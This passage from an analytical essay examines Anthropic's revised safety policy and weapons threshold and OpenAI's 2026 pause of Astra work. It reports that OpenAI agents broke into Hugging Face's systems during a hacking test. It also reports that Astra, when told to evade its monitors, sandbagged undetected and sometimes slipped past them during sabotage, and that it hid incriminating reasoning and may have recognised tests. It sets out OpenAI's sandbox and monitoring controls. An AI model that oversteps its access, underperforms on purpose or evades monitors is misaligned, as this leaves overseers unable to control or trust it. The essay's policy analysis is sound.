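His distinction is fair, but it shouldn't reassure outsiders much. An executive who orders a tester to change a result may leave a record, and the tester can complain. But even without an order, a dozen tired people can read ambiguous results in the way that lets everyone carry on. This gets easier as the assessments become more subjective. Removing the penalty helps with that problem, as Karnofsky argues, but it also means that an unwelcome result no longer stops anything. Another commenter was astonished that people could write so much about the decision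 without mentioning that Amodei and Karnofsky both stood to gain financially from Anthropic's success.

Habryka complained that, before the change, Anthropic employees had assured him at various events that the company was aiming to withstand state-backed hackers and would pause if it couldn't. He had told them that this was unachievable and that Anthropic would change its ASL-4 security requirements before it had to meet them, which is roughly what it did in February 2026.

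He thought the assurances had done harm in the meantime. He often met people who believed it was very important to beat China to powerful AI. When he objected that China would steal the weights, they replied that Anthropic had committed to preventing that. If his account is accurate, a promise of future security made some people more comfortable with a race, even though no company had met the standard or declared it met.

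Another participant had discussed the merits of RAND's top security level with people in AI policy and had never heard any of them bring up Anthropic's policy. Habryka replied that he was thinking mainly of people who don't work in computer security. His evidence is his own memory of private conversations, so it can't show how common the reaction was. But a company's promises can reach funders, officials and job applicants years before an auditor could test them, and those people also affect how fast AI develops.

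### A revised threshold for new weapons

Since February 2026, crossing a capability threshold no longer stops Anthropic from releasing a model, so the company has less to gain by changing its thresholds. On 26 May 2026, it still revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern".

ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, compares the threshold's old and new wording. The old wording focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new wording concerns whether a model could functionally replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic regards this as a clarification, not a change of substance.

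The new wording looks like more than a clarification. Suppose a model lets a competent team finish its work in half the time, but the team still needs a virologist of a kind that only a few laboratories employ. That much help might have been enough under the old wording, but the model hasn't replaced the virologist, as the new wording requires. Anthropic focuses on replacing such experts because it considers rare expert talent the limiting factor in developing new weapons. If that's correct, a model that only speeds up everything else leaves the main obstacle in place.

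In June 2026, Anthropic published its assessment of Fable 5, which it made generally available, and Mythos 5, the most capable model it had trained. It treated Mythos 5 as able to help people make known weapons, but judged that the model hadn't crossed the threshold for helping them make new ones. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic came to the same overall conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July. In September it again judged, "with some uncertainty", that a new model, Mythos 5.1, fell short of the threshold.

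Significant help for well-resourced attackers sounds close to what the old threshold described. That doesn't establish that Mythos 5 would have crossed it, because "significantly" isn't a measurement and a well-funded group may lack experts. As with the insider footnote, the dates don't show why Anthropic made the change.

If Anthropic had judged the threshold crossed, it would have had to extend its ASL-3 protections and admit in a Risk Report that it fell short of its own advice to the industry. This would have been embarrassing, but Anthropic could still have released Mythos 5 to customers. Competition therefore explains the June release better than the revised wording does.

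Outsiders could find out whether the revision mattered, without guessing at anyone's motives, if Anthropic gave its evidence on Mythos 5 to several independent weapons experts and asked each to apply the old and new wordings. If each expert gave the same answer under both, the revision made no difference to the judgement in June.

### OpenAI stops work on Astra

The clearest case of work that stopped and restarted comes from OpenAI. In July 2026, some of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then reviewed the jobs one by one. It also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding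 good results, of its latest models intended for release.

OpenAI then had a second reason to stop, which concerned Astra, a model that wasn't involved in the break-in. On the night of 6 August, staff concluded that they couldn't rule out that Astra was at the "Critical" level for hacking, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The next day, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing all internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls.

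OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that some Astra work already met the new requirements by 18 August, while many other jobs and the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run were still waiting. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that a large run restarted on 28 August, after the new requirements "were put in place". In the same statement, on 1 September, the company confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and called its safeguards sufficient for release.

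| Work OpenAI stopped | When it stopped | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet | Immediately after the break-in | Some resumed by 18 August under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | After the break-in, for two weeks | Resumed at a smaller scale |
| Astra work that didn't meet the stricter controls | 7 August | "A significant number" of jobs still paused on 18 August |
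| A large run for future versions of Astra | Still on hold on 18 August | Restarted on 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental runs | Date not given | Still on hold on 1 September |

The public learned of the restart four days after it happened, so an internal decision allowed the work to resume and the public declaration only reported it. People who rely on press releases to detect a licensing effect in training will usually detect it late.

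Whether this counts as a licensing effect depends on the comparison. If OpenAI had set the new requirements and failed to meet them, the large run would presumably have stayed on hold, so meeting them caused the restart. But if OpenAI had never set them, the run would probably have started earlier and in a less secure environment, so the requirements delayed the risky work and made it somewhat safer. People who worry about declarations tend to make the first comparison, and people who defend frameworks tend to make the second. Both comparisons are sound, but only the second shows whether the requirements were worth having.

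### What the new requirements protected against

OpenAI's requirements were mostly about containing its own models. Any code a model writes must now run in a stronger sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what the code can reach. OpenAI also rearranged its networks so that breaking into one job wouldn't be enough to reach the internet or the rest of the company. Automated monitors now check what the models do and, where available, their written reasoning. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it's a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. Monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it watches.

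Weight theft plays a smaller part. On 7 August, OpenAI listed better protection and encryption of model weights among its new controls. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the company encrypted Astra's checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, and tightened access to them. But in its main argument for the release, OpenAI considered two ways Astra could cause serious harm, and neither was weight theft. Malicious people could use the model, or the model could take harmful actions that nobody had authorised.

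OpenAI's case for releasing Astra depends on controlling who can do what with it. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. Fortune reported that they included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. Everyone else got a model that refuses such requests, with classifiers and monitors around it. None of these limits would stop someone who stole the model's weights. The new network controls probably also help prevent theft. But in its statements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, OpenAI didn't say what kinds of thieves it expected its protections to stop, so outsiders can't compare those protections with ASL-3 or RAND's levels.

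The case for containment also had a weakness. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI had spent the summer extending its monitoring, but it found Astra less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, which made the new model harder to monitor.

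OpenAI relied on evidence that Astra would rarely attempt a break-in. It built a simulation from the hardest tasks in the test that had led to the earlier break-in, with tempting targets that the models were not supposed to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but six days after the release OpenAI added a caution that a lack of failures in such tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. It also told readers to consider the signs that Astra can recognise a test, which matter because a model that behaves well only because it suspects a test would get the same score.

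### Who decided the requirements were met

OpenAI itself decided that the research environment met the new requirements, and it named no outside organisation that had confirmed this before the large run restarted. In August it had promised to work with government agencies and AI safety organisations, but their job was to test what Astra could do. Outside red-teamers also looked for ways to misuse the model. Neither job requires inspecting the network where OpenAI trains its models.

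OpenAI also wrote the requirements while the work was stopped. After the break-in, it "defined and started implementing" them over several weeks, with expensive training runs on hold pending the result. It may have chosen the controls it needed, or been tempted to choose those its engineers could finish by the end of August. Outsiders have no earlier text to compare them with. In May 2025, by contrast, Greenblatt could compare Anthropic's old and new footnotes and see who was no longer in scope.

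The requirements seem to have been more than a formality, though. OpenAI admitted that they had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and some small runs were still waiting after the large one had restarted. A company that only wanted an excuse to resume would have had little reason to keep the small runs on hold or to mention them. All of this comes from OpenAI's own statements, but the company had no obvious reason to invent a claim as unflattering as losing weeks of work.

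### Whether competition would have led to the same launches

A sceptic could argue that declarations have little effect on what developers do. On this view, companies release models because their rivals do, and they announce that a standard has been met because they need something to say about safety when they release a model.

In September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 on the same day that OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) puts the two announcements a few hours apart. The timing seems consistent with competitive pressure, and with its main rival that close, OpenAI was unlikely to keep Astra off the market for long. However, companies prepare such launches over weeks, so the timing doesn't show that either company was reacting to the other.

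Competition can explain OpenAI's hurry but not its pause in August, when it lost research time while its rivals kept working. Competition also can't easily explain why some Astra work continued during those weeks while other Astra work waited, since OpenAI faced the same rivals throughout. The stated difference was whether each job met the new controls. The jobs differed in other ways too, because OpenAI moved safety research into the new environments first and held the large run back longer than other training. Even so, this comparison is better evidence than any launch date that a security requirement can hold work back and that meeting the requirement can restart it.

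The same evidence suggests the effect was small. Astra came out a few weeks late. If OpenAI had needed a year to meet its requirements, competition might well have led it to change them.

Under Anthropic's old policy, a pause for ASL-4 could have lasted years. Anthropic removed the pause rule before it had to choose between following it and keeping up with competitors. Karnofsky argues that Anthropic wouldn't be competitive if it gave its business needs almost no weight relative to safety. He also thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

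Competition is a strong explanation for the release of Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic had prepared ASL-3 in advance for its next leading model, and its account of the decision doesn't describe holding back a finished model until the standard was met. If the security work had run a few weeks late, Anthropic might have delayed the launch, as OpenAI did with Astra. If it had run a year late, Karnofsky's view of how companies behave implies that Anthropic would have found another way to release the model. The declaration may therefore have affected the month in which Opus 4 was released, but Anthropic would probably have released it eventually in any case.

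Karnofsky's scepticism about pauses has proved only partly right. OpenAI slowed down in August 2026, partly because of its framework, although a few weeks may be less than the "significant amount" he had in mind. In November, Anthropic postponed a training run though no fixed standard required it to. Both companies were therefore freer to delay than the usual talk of a race suggests.

Anthropic plans to end its delay in January, which could help show whether security or competition determines when it trains. If the new computing systems meant to protect its weights are late and Anthropic holds the training run until they are ready, the need for better security will have set the start date, even though no rule required it. If Anthropic starts the run on time with the systems unfinished, competition will be the more likely explanation for the timing, regardless of what the company declares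 that day.
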